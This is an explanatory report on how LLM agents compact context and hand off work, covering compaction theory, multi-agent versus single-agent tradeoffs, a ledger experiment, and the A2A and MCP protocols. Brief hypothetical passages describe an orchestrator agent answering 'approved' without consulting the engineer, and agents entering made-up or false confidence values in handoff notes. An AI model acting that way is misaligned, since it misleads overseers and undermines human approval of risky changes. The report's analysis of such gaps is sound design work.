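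Xie and colleagues prove that, for some tasks and some limited readers, a short message can contain everything relevant and still leave the reader with close to chance accuracy, even though the reader makes no errors when given the raw context. The form of the message also matters in practice. When they recoded messages without changing the target, accuracy fell by 13.5, 6 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks and did not change on a fourth.

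The loss can be divided into what the sender knew but did not write, what the message contained but the reader did not notice, and what the reader noticed but did not turn into the right action. To isolate the reader's part, eight models were given the same messages on ContextBench. Six of them chose both the right target and the right action about 70% of the time. GLM-5 had the highest rate of choosing the right target, 74.1%, but got both right only 38.2% of the time. For MiniMax-M2.5 the figures were 61.3% and 3.6%. In a similar replay with messages from GPT-5.4, the wrong choice was to read a file where the answer key had "edit". An agent that reads a file before editing it may only be careful, so the scores probably exaggerate the failure.

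### The smallest possible summary

An agent that compacts its context has to write the summary before it knows the next question. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as two games. In both, a player sees the full history and must reduce it to fit a budget, and then a question arrives that must be answered from what remains. In the Context Selection Game, the player may only keep some of the original items, such as messages or tool results. In the Context Generation Game, the player may write anything that fits, including a summary or an encoding of the history.

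The main theorem is that the smallest workable budget in the generation game equals the "one-way communication complexity" of a classic problem, in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question, and Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing what he will ask. The proof is almost immediate, because the summary is Alice's message to Bob. The theorem is useful because decades of results about the classic problem now apply to compaction.

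A lower bound on summary length from this theory applies to every summarizer, including future models. Suppose an agent records the software packages that a project uses, and a user may later ask whether any of them is on some list of packages with security flaws. If the summary must be enough to answer that question for every possible list, it must determine exactly which packages the project uses, so it needs about as much space as the packages' names. The bound applies only to a reader that has nothing but the summary, so the agent can avoid it by saving the names to a file and searching that file. An upper bound shows only that some method can produce a short enough summary, and a language model may not be able to carry out that method.

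A message that keeps the original items can be longer than one that encodes the needed information in a new form. Suppose any of 1,024 known items may be present and the receiver needs to know which ones are. One bit per item is enough, for a total of 1,024 bits. Keeping the items that are present takes 10 bits each, or up to 10,240 bits.

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8, had the service summarize them, and asked the model whether particular addresses had been on the list. They stated in the instructions that the summary would be used only to answer such questions. Over three runs the model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time. The summaries described the general character of the addresses, with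 remarks on phishing pages and Canadian hockey, which did not help the model identify particular addresses. Each summary was about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address, so no method could have done well at that length. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) gives a lower bound on the chance of error that applies to any kind of memory. The chance of error is at least (H − M − 1) / log₂ N, where H is the uncertainty of the answer in bits, M is the size of the memory in bits, and N is the number of possible answers. With 1,024 equally likely answers and a 4-bit memory, this gives (10 − 4 − 1) / 10, or at least 50%. The bound is loose in this case, since even the best strategy would be wrong about 98% of the time.

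They also estimate how many bits are needed to summarize before the question is known, and equate this with the entropy of the question, which would be 10 bits for a 1,024-row manual. The lookup results above show that this estimate is far too low, because a summary that must work for any row needs about one bit per row, or around a thousand bits in all.

### When each agent holds part of the input

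Those bounds concern a single message. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study how many messages agents must exchange when a long input is split equally among them. Their proofs assume an idealized version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and messages of one symbol each.

| Task | Example | Messages needed | Time saved by adding agents |
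|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the value stored under a given key | A fixed number, however many agents there are | None |
| State tracking | Decide whether a long string has an even number of 1s | Grows with the number of agents | Nearly proportional to their number, up to a point |
| Multi-step reasoning | Name the boss of George's friend | Grows with the number of steps | None in the worst case |

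In recall, every agent knows the key, and only the agent that finds the value has to report it. In state tracking, the agents can work on their parts in parallel, but all of them must report. If one agent doesn't report whether its part has an even number of 1s, the receiver can only guess whether the total is even. In multi-step reasoning, such as finding the boss of someone's friend, no agent can look up the boss until one has identified the friend, so when different agents hold the facts, each step requires a message and a wait.

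Saving time by sharing an input among agents always requires messages between them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if a fixed number of messages is enough for a task, however many agents share the input, a single agent could solve it in a fixed number of steps. They also prove that a team cannot reduce total computation by more than a constant factor. Experiments with two Llama 3 models mostly matched the predictions, although a majority vote sometimes beat the step-by-step exchange on the shortest multi-step questions, which had four steps.

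### The question has to be known

In all of these results, the decisions the receiver may face are fixed in advance. Chu and Shen told their agents how the cases were generated. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that whenever a short, useful exchange exists, a program can efficiently find a reasonably short one, but the program needs the probability of every combination of things the agents might see. The agents in the Rizvi-Martel study all know the question.

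Tirmazi and colleagues assume the least. They bound the average error when the history and the question come from a known distribution, and the worst-case error when they don't. Even the worst-case bound requires that the possible questions be specified and that the question not depend on the summary. But an agent's next question often does depend on the summary, and the theory does not yet cover this case. For example, a coding agent that reads that the retry code is at fault will ask about the retry code.

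In the billing case, a note with enough information to choose the first repair could leave out the two unexplained double charges, which the coder would need to know about only if that repair failed. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude from their survey that being able to retrieve what a summary left out usually matters more than having a better rule for choosing what to keep. For the coder, that would mean having access to the investigator's log as well as the note.

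## When splitting work costs more than it saves

Agents that split a task can lose information at each handoff, so splitting is worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh that loss. Some researchers have proved that a single agent does at least as well as a team, and others have proved that a team's advantage grows as tasks get longer. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how a long context affects an agent and whether the team may use more computation.

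### The case for one agent

Tran and Kiela base their proof on the data processing inequality, which implies that a note can't contain more information about the answer than the history it was written from. To test this, they gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates to reason before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on questions that required combining several facts. They report that the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every limit except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

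With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the three kinds of team in which several agents worked on the whole question came within a percentage point of the single agent's 42.6%. The two kinds that divided the question into parts still trailed, at 38.7% and 39.9%. The lasting disadvantage therefore seems to come more from dividing the question than from using several agents.

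When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team working in sequence clearly beat the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what fills a real agent's context.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general version. They model a team as a network of agents that pass limited messages towards a final decision, and compare it with an ideal decision maker that has the same information and uses it as well as possible. The team can't outperform this decision maker unless its extra agents bring in new information, such as a tool's output or a database lookup. By this standard, a reviewer in the billing example who only rereads the investigator's evidence adds nothing, while one who forces a slow answer on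 the test system adds new information.

No real model is an ideal decision maker. According to *PACE* (2026), Tran and Kiela's bound applies in practice only if the single agent and the team have the same total reasoning budget and the single agent's reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows. The argument also depends on limiting the messages between agents. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) states that a team whose agents can exchange unlimited text can simulate any single agent.

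### The case for a team

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that a team's relative advantage over a single agent grows with the number of steps in a task and the number of skills each step needs. In their model, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake about 12% of the time. Suppose instead that three such agents attempt each step and, as in the proofs, a selector then chooses one of their answers. If the selector picks a right answer 95% of the time when there is one, the team completes all 20 steps about 35% of the time. In experiments with Qwen-2.5-32B on mathematics and creative writing, they also found larger gains on longer tasks.

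But the team makes at least three times as many model calls, and no agent hands over unfinished work. Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that the theorem is therefore about repeated attempts and has little bearing on dividing a task. The theorem also assumes that attempts fail independently, whereas copies of one model often fail on the same problems. If 5.5% of attempts at a step fail and the failures have a correlation of 0.12, a majority vote's error rate could stay as high as 3.1% however many copies vote.

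Splitting worked better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where agents solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the agents made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. Each agent moved one disk and saw only the overall strategy and the current position of the disks. Several agents voted on every move until one answer was far enough ahead.

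The next agent needs to know only the position of the disks, so these handoffs lose nothing. Most work can't be described so compactly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, use the term "coordination tax" for the overhead of compressing a shared context into messages. Anchan and Sen report that this study found that using teams improved performance on some kinds of task but reduced it by up to 70% on sequential planning.

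### What Cognition and Anthropic advised

Engineers had the same argument in June 2025, when Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a post by its co-founder Walden Yan. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the post as saying that running several collaborating agents "only results in fragile systems". *Cognition / Devin* summarizes the post's first principle as sharing an agent's full record instead of single messages, because a subagent with only a description of its own part doesn't know what others have already decided. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, gives the example of building a clone of the video game Flappy Bird. If one agent makes the scenery and another makes the bird, each can choose a style that doesn't suit the other's work.

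Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, from the same month, reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. The advantage was greatest on questions that need several independent lines of search. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who had doubted that such systems were worth the complexity, wrote that the article had changed his mind.

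The comparison did not control for computation. *Evaluating the Hype* quotes Anthropic's figures that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, which may account for some of the 90.2% improvement. The two companies were also considering different kinds of work. Subagents that search separate sources can report separately, but the pieces of one program have to fit together.

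By April 2026, Cognition was running its own teams of agents. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* describes managing agents that direct week-long work and a reviewing agent that finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, 58% of them severe. Those figures don't show how many of the bugs the coding agent would have found on its own. Cognition still has trouble training models to delegate and communicate. According to gu-log's *multi-agent*, a collection of article summaries, Cognition's rule is now that only one agent makes changes while the others advise.

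gu-log also describes a later Anthropic guide that advises most developers against using several agents. It makes exceptions for work that would clutter one agent's context, work that can proceed in parallel, and work that needs specialists. The two companies are now much closer than they were in 2025.

### Weighing context length against handoffs

Anchan and Sen address the disagreement with a calculation. Their example is a ledger, a list of transactions that an agent must process in order while keeping a running balance. Each transaction is one step, and one mistake makes the result wrong.

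The cost of a step is the negative natural logarithm of its chance of success, in nats. A step that succeeds 95% of the time costs about 0.05. Adding the costs of steps is equivalent to multiplying their chances of success, so a task with total cost G succeeds with probability e^(−G). In the simplest version of the model, a step's cost rises linearly with the number of tokens in the agent's context.

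| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the ledger example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Number of steps in the task | Varies |
| c₀ | Tokens in the task statement | 1,000 |
| k | Tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| s | Tokens in the summary that a new agent receives | 300 |
| g₀ | Cost of a step before any effect of context length | 0.002 nats |
| λ | Extra cost of a step for each token in the context | 0.000005 nats |
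| h | Handoff tax, the added cost of starting from a summary once the effect of context length is removed | 0.02 nats |
| m | Number of steps that each agent handles | Varies |

With these illustrative values, a single agent fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

Now suppose a new agent handles every transaction. At step t, the single agent's context contains c₀ + kt tokens, while a new agent's contains c₀ + s + k. The new agent has k(t − 1) − s fewer tokens to read, which saves λ(k(t − 1) − s) nats. The handoff costs h. Adding up the savings from step 2 to step L and subtracting the L − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of splitting:

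D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

This is positive once L exceeds 2(h + λs)/(λk), so the crossover depth, the smallest number of steps at which splitting wins, is

L* = ⌊2(h + λs)/(λk)⌋ + 1

The brackets mean "round down", and L* is never less than 2. For the ledger, 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 is 21.5, so L* is 22. If the only alternative is a new agent for each transaction, one agent should process up to 21 transactions alone.

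If context length has no effect, λ is zero and splitting never helps, as the single-agent side concludes. If the effect levels off in very long contexts, splitting can still help, but only if the total saving over one agent's share of the work can exceed h. Under the model, the Towers of Hanoi run needed lossless handoffs because, with a million of them, even a loss of 0.00001 nats each would cut the chance of success to about 0.005%.

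Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which splitting work among agents helped on some tasks but not others. On reasoning tests with short contexts, sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common beat six systems that automatically design teams of agents in almost every comparison, often at under a tenth of the cost. On a task with investors' transactions buried in long price tables, an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. The same design raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, since shortening the context does little for a model that fails even with a short one.

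### How much work per agent, and how long a summary

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful. If each agent handles m steps, the handoff tax comes to about h/m per step, while the growth of the context within each agent's share costs about λkm/2 per step. Longer shares lower the first cost and raise the second. On a long task, their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m* = √(2h/(λk))

Under this square-root rule, each agent should handle twice as many steps if handoffs become four times as costly. For the ledger, √(0.04/0.002) is about 4.5, so each agent should handle four or five transactions.

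With 100 transactions and the values in the table, a single agent succeeds about 0.002% of the time, a chain with one transaction per agent 5%, and a chain with five per agent 16%. Giving each agent five transactions also lowers the point at which splitting beats using a single agent, from 22 transactions in the first calculation to 8. The square-root rule can mislead on short tasks because the last agent's share may be too small to justify a handoff, so it is safer to add up the costs directly.

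A longer summary reduces the handoff tax, h, if it includes more of what the next agent needs, but it also lengthens that agent's context. The best length is the point at which one more token reduces h by as much as the loss it adds through the longer context. When each agent handles one step, that loss is λ per token. In the ledger, 100 more tokens add a loss of 0.0005 nats, so they should be included only if they reduce the tax by more than that. An agent with five steps has the extra text in its context for all five, so the 100 tokens must reduce the tax by more than 0.0025 nats.

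Both rules need a measured λ, which depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the same 100 arithmetic problems with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in the context. The share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%, though most of these still contained the right number. A developer who checks only the arithmetic would conclude that splitting the work has no benefit, even though software that looks for the answer line would fail on a quarter of the responses.

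### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then had gpt-oss-20b process ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, 100 of each length. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by ID. For example, a reversal undid a deposit or withdrawal made 3 to 12 steps earlier, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note.

One system was a single agent with a growing conversation. The other gave each new agent five transactions and a note from its predecessor. Anchan and Sen told each outgoing agent to write a note of about 300 tokens listing the balance, every open hold (money set aside for later release), and the IDs and amounts of the last twelve transactions.

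Over 17,000 steps, the single agent failed on 2.7% of steps with under 2,000 tokens in context and on 71% of those with over 36,000. The failure rate rose far more steeply than in the arithmetic test, probably because each step here depended on earlier material. For the predictions, Anchan and Sen left out percentage fees, which an agent gets wrong whenever the balance it starts from is wrong.

An experiment on 100 other ledgers measured how a handoff affects the failure rate. One agent processed twelve transactions. The next five were then processed twice, once by that agent in the same conversation and once by a new agent working from a note. Steps failed 5.2% of the time with the full history and less often with a note, whatever its length.

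| Average length of the note | Steps that failed after the handoff | Handoff tax |
|---|---|---|
| 137 tokens | 3.2% | 0.077 nats |
| 183 tokens | 2.0% | 0.036 nats |
| 255 tokens | 1.8% | 0.015 nats |

The estimated tax is positive even though the notes helped. Based on the measured effect of context length, the shorter context should have saved 0.172 nats over the five transactions. With the 183-token notes used in the main test, the saving was 0.026 nats smaller. One note in 100 also lacked the correct balance, which adds 0.010 nats to the tax. The estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18), so the true tax could be zero.

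From these measurements, Anchan and Sen calculated that splitting should become the better choice at 10 transactions (range 6 to 27). They also predicted how often each system would complete a whole ledger with every step correct, apart from fees, and every note passing on the balance unchanged.

| Transactions | Predicted, one agent | Predicted, split | Observed, one agent | Observed, split | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, split |
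|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The split system outperformed the single agent at all three ledger lengths, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. But all three lengths are above the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not test whether a single agent does better on shorter ledgers. Anchan and Sen also decided how to analyse the data only after all the runs had finished, which makes the close match less impressive.

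Both systems had the same budget for each transaction, but the split system's notes were not counted in it. At 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent (1,611 versus 806). At 100 transactions, both generated about 10,000, but the single agent had to read ten times as much as the split system because it reread its whole conversation at every step.

The result comes from one small model on one synthetic task, and the task made it easy to write complete notes. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, and the notes listed the last twelve transactions and all open holds, so a correct note contained everything the next agent could need. The investigator in the billing example has no list that is certain to cover what the next agent needs, so its handoff tax could be much higher. Larger models may also handle long contexts better, which would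 make a single agent the better choice for longer tasks. However, Willison wrote in 2026 that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000 tokens, even for models that accept a million.

### If the assumptions fail

The model multiplies the chances of success at each step, which assumes that steps fail independently. In practice, failures cluster on the harder ledgers, so more ledgers are completed without a failure than the model predicts. Clustering would explain why the single agent did 4 points better than predicted at 20 transactions and 5 points better at 50. Where the effect is strong, following the formula could mean splitting the work too early.

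Errors can also cause later errors. In the split system, fees failed 7% of the time in the first ten transactions and 72% after the fiftieth, even though later agents didn't have longer contexts. Most of the late failures followed a wrong balance, and when the preceding balance was right, only 3 of 55 late fees failed. A new agent gets a short context but accepts the balance in the note, so a mistake by the first agent can reach the last.

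The assumption that every handoff carries the same tax is at least as important. Later notes may have more to cover, or may lose facts that earlier notes kept, since each is partly a summary of the one before. Suppose the tax in the original example, with one transaction per agent, rose by 0.002 nats with each handoff, a tenth of its initial value. It would then grow as fast as the saving from a shorter context, and splitting would never help, however long the ledger.

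## Message formats and protocol standards

A handoff takes less work when the note reliably contains what the next agent needs. Developers can encourage this by fixing the message format in advance, so that software rejects a note with a part missing. Researchers have designed such formats since around 1990, long before language models could write the messages. They soon ran into the problem of how to define what a message means, which newer standards mostly don't address.

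### The first agent languages

Early agent languages labeled every message with the name of a speech act, so that the receiving program could tell a report from a request without interpreting the wording. Philosophers use the term "speech act" for an action performed by speaking, such as making a promise by saying "I promise to pay."

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It split into dialects, and agents from different projects couldn't understand one another. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, hoped to avoid this with FIPA-ACL (ACL stands for "agent communication language"). FIPA (2002) lists 13 fields for a message but requires only the "performative", which names the speech act. In the billing example, the investigator might ask the coder to run a test like this:

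| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | request | Names the speech act |
| sender, receiver | investigator, coder | Identify the two agents |
| content | Force a slow answer on the test system | States what the sender wants |
| language, ontology | A formal language, a billing vocabulary | Tell the receiver how to read the content |
| protocol | fipa-request | Names the expected pattern of replies |
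| conversation-id | billing-fault-1 | Groups the messages of one exchange |
| reply-with | test-1 | Gives a label for the reply to repeat |
| reply-by | 17:00 | Sets the latest time for a reply |

The other three fields redirect replies, describe the content's encoding and identify the message being answered. Real content would be in the formal language, not English.

None of the 13 fields in a FIPA-ACL message holds a level of confidence. Developers may add fields with the prefix "X-", so an agent could send an "X-confidence" of 0.7, but FIPA doesn't define what such a field means. KQML and Arcol, the France Télécom language that FIPA-ACL grew out of, had speech acts for asserting, asking and requesting, but none for permitting or forbidding. An agent using either language would have had to pass on an engineer's ban as a statement of fact.

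### Meaning that nobody can check

Arcol and FIPA's agent communication language defined a message by the sender's state of mind. In Arcol, an agent could inform another of something only if it believed the statement, thought the receiver did not yet believe it, and intended to change that. FIPA softened some of these conditions.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) objected that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of agents that different people have built in different ways, so an observer can't establish which agent broke the standard when an exchange goes wrong. The same difficulty applies to language models, since asking the investigator whether it believed its diagnosis only produces another message. Arcol's conditions also ruled out some useful messages, such as the investigator reminding the coder of a rule that the coder already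 knew.

One reply was to define a message by the public commitment it creates. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, describe a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor some result if a condition holds. A merchant's offer, for example, commits the merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays. Accepting the investigator's request could commit the coder, if the double charge doesn't appear, to report back before changing any code. Anyone with the messages and the history of code changes could check whether it did.

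In that paper, nine researchers agreed that open systems need social definitions of this kind, and that FIPA-ACL's definitions were unsuitable. They disagreed about how much commitments could achieve. Jones and Artikis doubted that commitments alone were enough, and Dignum warned about how much computation flexible, meaning-based protocols require. Singh proposed giving up on a general-purpose language, because the meaning of a message depends on where agents use it. Chopra pointed out that messages can cross in transit, so a customer may infer that a merchant has a commitment while the merchant infers that it has none.

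Interaction protocols offered a more modest solution by fixing which messages may follow which, so that an observer can check the sequence without knowing what any agent believes. For example, an agent that receives a request may have to agree or refuse and then report success or failure. FIPA advised developers to use such protocols and called doing without them "an extremely ambitious undertaking". But an agent can send its messages in the correct order and still report something false. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, argue that specifying fields and message order is enough for traditional software, but that protocols for independent agents must also specify what the messages mean.

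### One task in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a standard for delegating work between agents that may come from different companies. Google released it in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. More than 150 organizations support A2A.

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that agents cannot see one another's memory, tools or plans. They work with four main objects:

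| Object | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Agent card | A public description of the agent, with its skills, address and login requirements |
| Task | An ID, the current state, any results and some of the message history |
| Message | An ID, the sender's role and one or more parts, each with text, a file, a link or structured data |
| Artifact | An output of the task, such as a document or a code change |

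Suppose the coder belongs to another company and the orchestrator reaches it through A2A. The task might go as follows:

| What happens | State of the task |
|---|---|
| The coder's server accepts the orchestrator's message and creates a task | Submitted |
| The coder reproduces the fault and writes a repair | Working |
| The coder sees that correcting old records would change the production table, and asks whether the engineer has approved this | Input required |
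| The orchestrator sends an answer with the same task ID | Working |
| The coder returns the repair as an artifact | Completed |

A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected, and it can pause in a separate state when the agent needs login credentials. A ninth value covers unknown states. According to the A2A Protocol guide to tasks, a finished task can't restart, so if the reviewer finds a bug, the orchestrator has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one.

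By default, the orchestrator's call returns only when the task ends or pauses, so the orchestrator receives the coder's question directly. If it chose an immediate return instead, it has to check for updates or subscribe to them, and it may not see the question until it does. The task ID identifies which task a question is about. In an example from *A2A protocol*, an article on Google's developer forum, an agent is arranging a flight and a hotel at once, and its question "How many travellers?" arrives with the ID of the flight-booking task.

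The protocol lets the coder stop and ask a question but doesn't specify when it should. It also doesn't show who answered. The specification describes the paused state as a need for "additional user input", but the client may be another agent, and every message from the client has the role "user". If the orchestrator replied "approved" without consulting the engineer, its message would have the same role as a reply typed by the engineer. Claude Code addresses this problem within a single product by labeling messages from other sessions.

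The A2A Protocol specification also warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information. Agents decide which messages to keep in a task's history, and a client that loses its connection may miss some updates. If the coder mentions the two unexplained charges only in a progress message, the orchestrator may never see them. The specification recommends using artifacts for results, so the coder's note about the charges is safer in the artifact that contains the repair.

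The standard allows agents to use message IDs to detect repeated messages but doesn't require it. An orchestrator that resends a request when the response is slow could therefore start the same job twice, much as the retry code in the example charges customers twice.

### Pausing for input in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases and search engines. In its current version, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers no longer keep a session with each client. A tool that needs an answer partway through a call returns an "input_required" result containing its questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. The previous version included long-running tasks in the core protocol, with an input-required state like A2A's. The MCP proposal that moved these tasks into an optional extension cites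 problems that developers had in practice.

The pause can help enforce a rule that was left out of a note. A tool that edits the production table could ask for confirmation every time, even if the engineer's ban never reached the orchestrator or the coder. Supabase, a database company, welcomed the feature as a way to confirm queries that would delete data. This protection works only if the client shows the question to a person.

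With sessions removed, a server that needs information from earlier calls can give the model an identifier to pass back as an argument. The model can see the identifier, but if it omits the identifier from its handoff note, its successor may be unable to continue the work.

### What a schema catches

A2A servers must validate a request's parameters before processing it, and should tell the client which parameter failed. Model Context Protocol defines a similar error for invalid tool arguments. But A2A's basic checks cover little of a note's content, because a text part can contain any text. The investigator's poor note from the start of this report, with its request to "clean up the affected records", would be a valid A2A message.

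MCP lets the developer of each tool set stricter rules. Every tool comes with a description of its schema, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Model Context Protocol also describes a change that now lets these schemas use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, a standard language for describing structured data. Developers can use it to write rules that link fields, such as requiring a note that reports an approval to name the approver.

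The developer of the billing system might write a schema for handoff notes. The schema would require a confidence between 0 and 1, the number of unexplained charges, a list of standing rules, and the status of any approval.

| Entry in the note | Result | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | Rejected | The value is missing |
| Confidence: "probably" | Rejected | The type is wrong |
| Confidence: 70 | Rejected | The number is out of range |
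| Confidence: 1.0 | Accepted | It is false, since the investigator is about 70% sure |
| Unexplained charges: 2 | Accepted | It is stale if a third has appeared since |
| Approval: granted by the engineer | Accepted | It is misleading if the engineer approved only a change to the test table |
| Standing rules: an empty list | Accepted, unless the schema demands at least one | The ban on changing the production table is missing |

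Software can catch the false, stale and misleading entries only by comparing the note with something outside it. It could recount the charges in the log, or look up the approval in the system where engineers record their decisions. A schema can help by requiring a reference to the log query or the approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) toolkit for Python describes even the name that an MCP server gives for itself as "self-reported and unverified".

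A required field can also encourage an agent to make up a value. An investigating agent with no real estimate still has to enter a number, and the coding agent that reads it can't distinguish it from a careful estimate. Allowing "unknown" reduces that pressure, though it also lets a careless agent skip making an estimate.

### Free text or fixed fields

Most of the evidence on whether fixed fields improve messages between language models is indirect. Agents do leave out information that a schema would require. In Chun and Ahmed's chain of agents with assigned roles, only about 46% of messages on coding problems contained an answer. Requiring an answer might not have helped, though, because hiding answers from the other agents fixed more runs than it broke.

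A message format with no field for reasoning could seriously reduce accuracy, although the effect may depend on the team of agents. In mathematics, hiding the reasoning lowered accuracy in one of Chun and Ahmed's agent chains and raised it in the other.

The order of the fields also matters, because a language model writes from beginning to end. If the form asks for the conclusion first, the model must state it before writing out the evidence. In the experiment by Imel and colleagues, asking for the evidence first clearly helped Llama-3.1-8B but not Qwen. Extra fields can do harm even when they are accurate, as did the tags in the same study that showed which agents had stated each fact.

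Templates can help by prompting for content that agents would otherwise leave out, as Li and colleagues found when they made each agent give facts and an argument against the leading option. But software that insists on a strict format will throw away some good work, such as the right answers without an answer line in Anchan and Sen's arithmetic test. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent reason in prose first and then fill in the fields, with one field left open for anything the designer didn't foresee, such as the two unexplained charges.

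### What the standards leave to developers

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field in version 1 of A2A. No field is specifically for confidence, evidence, open questions or standing constraints, so developers have to find other places for them.

| Information | Nearest place in A2A | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Free-form metadata | Agents share no standard name or scale for it |
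| Evidence | An artifact, or a reference to an earlier task | Nothing links it to the claim it supports |
| Open question | A message that pauses the task for input | A question that can wait has no field of its own |
| Standing constraint | The text of a message | Software can't tell it from any other sentence |

In MCP, the natural place for handoffs, summaries, clarification requests and uncertainty reports is a tool's output schema. Each developer writes these schemas separately, so a "confidence" of 0.7 could mean different things in the outputs of two tools.

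A2A lets developers define extensions that give metadata fixed names and types, and an agent card can mark an extension as required. If an extension defined a "standing rules" field, the coder's server could return an error to any client that doesn't declare support for it. This would guarantee only that the client declares support, so the orchestrator could still leave a rule out of the field, and the coder could still ignore a rule that was included.

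Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that later software can act on a model's doubt only if an earlier component has recorded it in a form that software can read, which is why it matters that messages have a place for confidence. They also argue that a confidence number needs context, including what the doubt is about, whose it is, and what decision it will inform. Without that context, the coder might copy the investigator's 0.7 into its own report, and the reviewer might take it as the chance that the repair works.

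## Handing unfinished work to another agent

The protocol standards let developers decide what a handoff note contains, so what the next agent receives depends largely on the defaults of the developers' tools. Some tools pass on the whole conversation by default, and others only a short report.

### What common tools pass on

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a handoff is a tool that a model can call. In an example from OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent that sorts customers' requests calls "transfer_to_refund_agent", and the refund agent takes over and sees the whole conversation. Docker's *Handoff Tool* works similarly, and Docker has a separate tool for delegating part of a job and collecting the result. Handing over the whole conversation, like a fork in Anthropic's toolkit, loses no information but saves no space in the context window.

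Developers using OpenAI's toolkit can shorten the history with a filter, a function that takes the conversation and returns an edited version. One ready-made filter removes every tool call. In the billing example, the coder would then see the investigator's remarks about the log but not the searches they were based on.

A subagent normally passes on only its final report. When an agent's context is compacted, the software tells the model what kind of note to write. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instruction used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model is told to write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", although the reader is normally the same model. The summary should cover progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the next steps, and any data needed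 to continue. The instruction doesn't mention failed attempts or levels of confidence. A second text presents the summary to the model that continues the task as another model's work, with an instruction to build on that work without repeating it. Neither text includes a suggestion to check the summary.

These default summaries can still work well. Yang and colleagues tested Codex's method, which keeps the user's messages alongside the summary, on coding tasks where a simulated user reveals the requirements gradually. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 75.4% of the tasks with this method and 65.6% with its full history. It solved 85.4% with the researchers' own method, which selects original messages instead of writing a summary. The selection is based on how strongly the model drew on each message earlier and whether the message shares names with the new request. On longer tasks in real code repositories,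 the two methods scored about the same.

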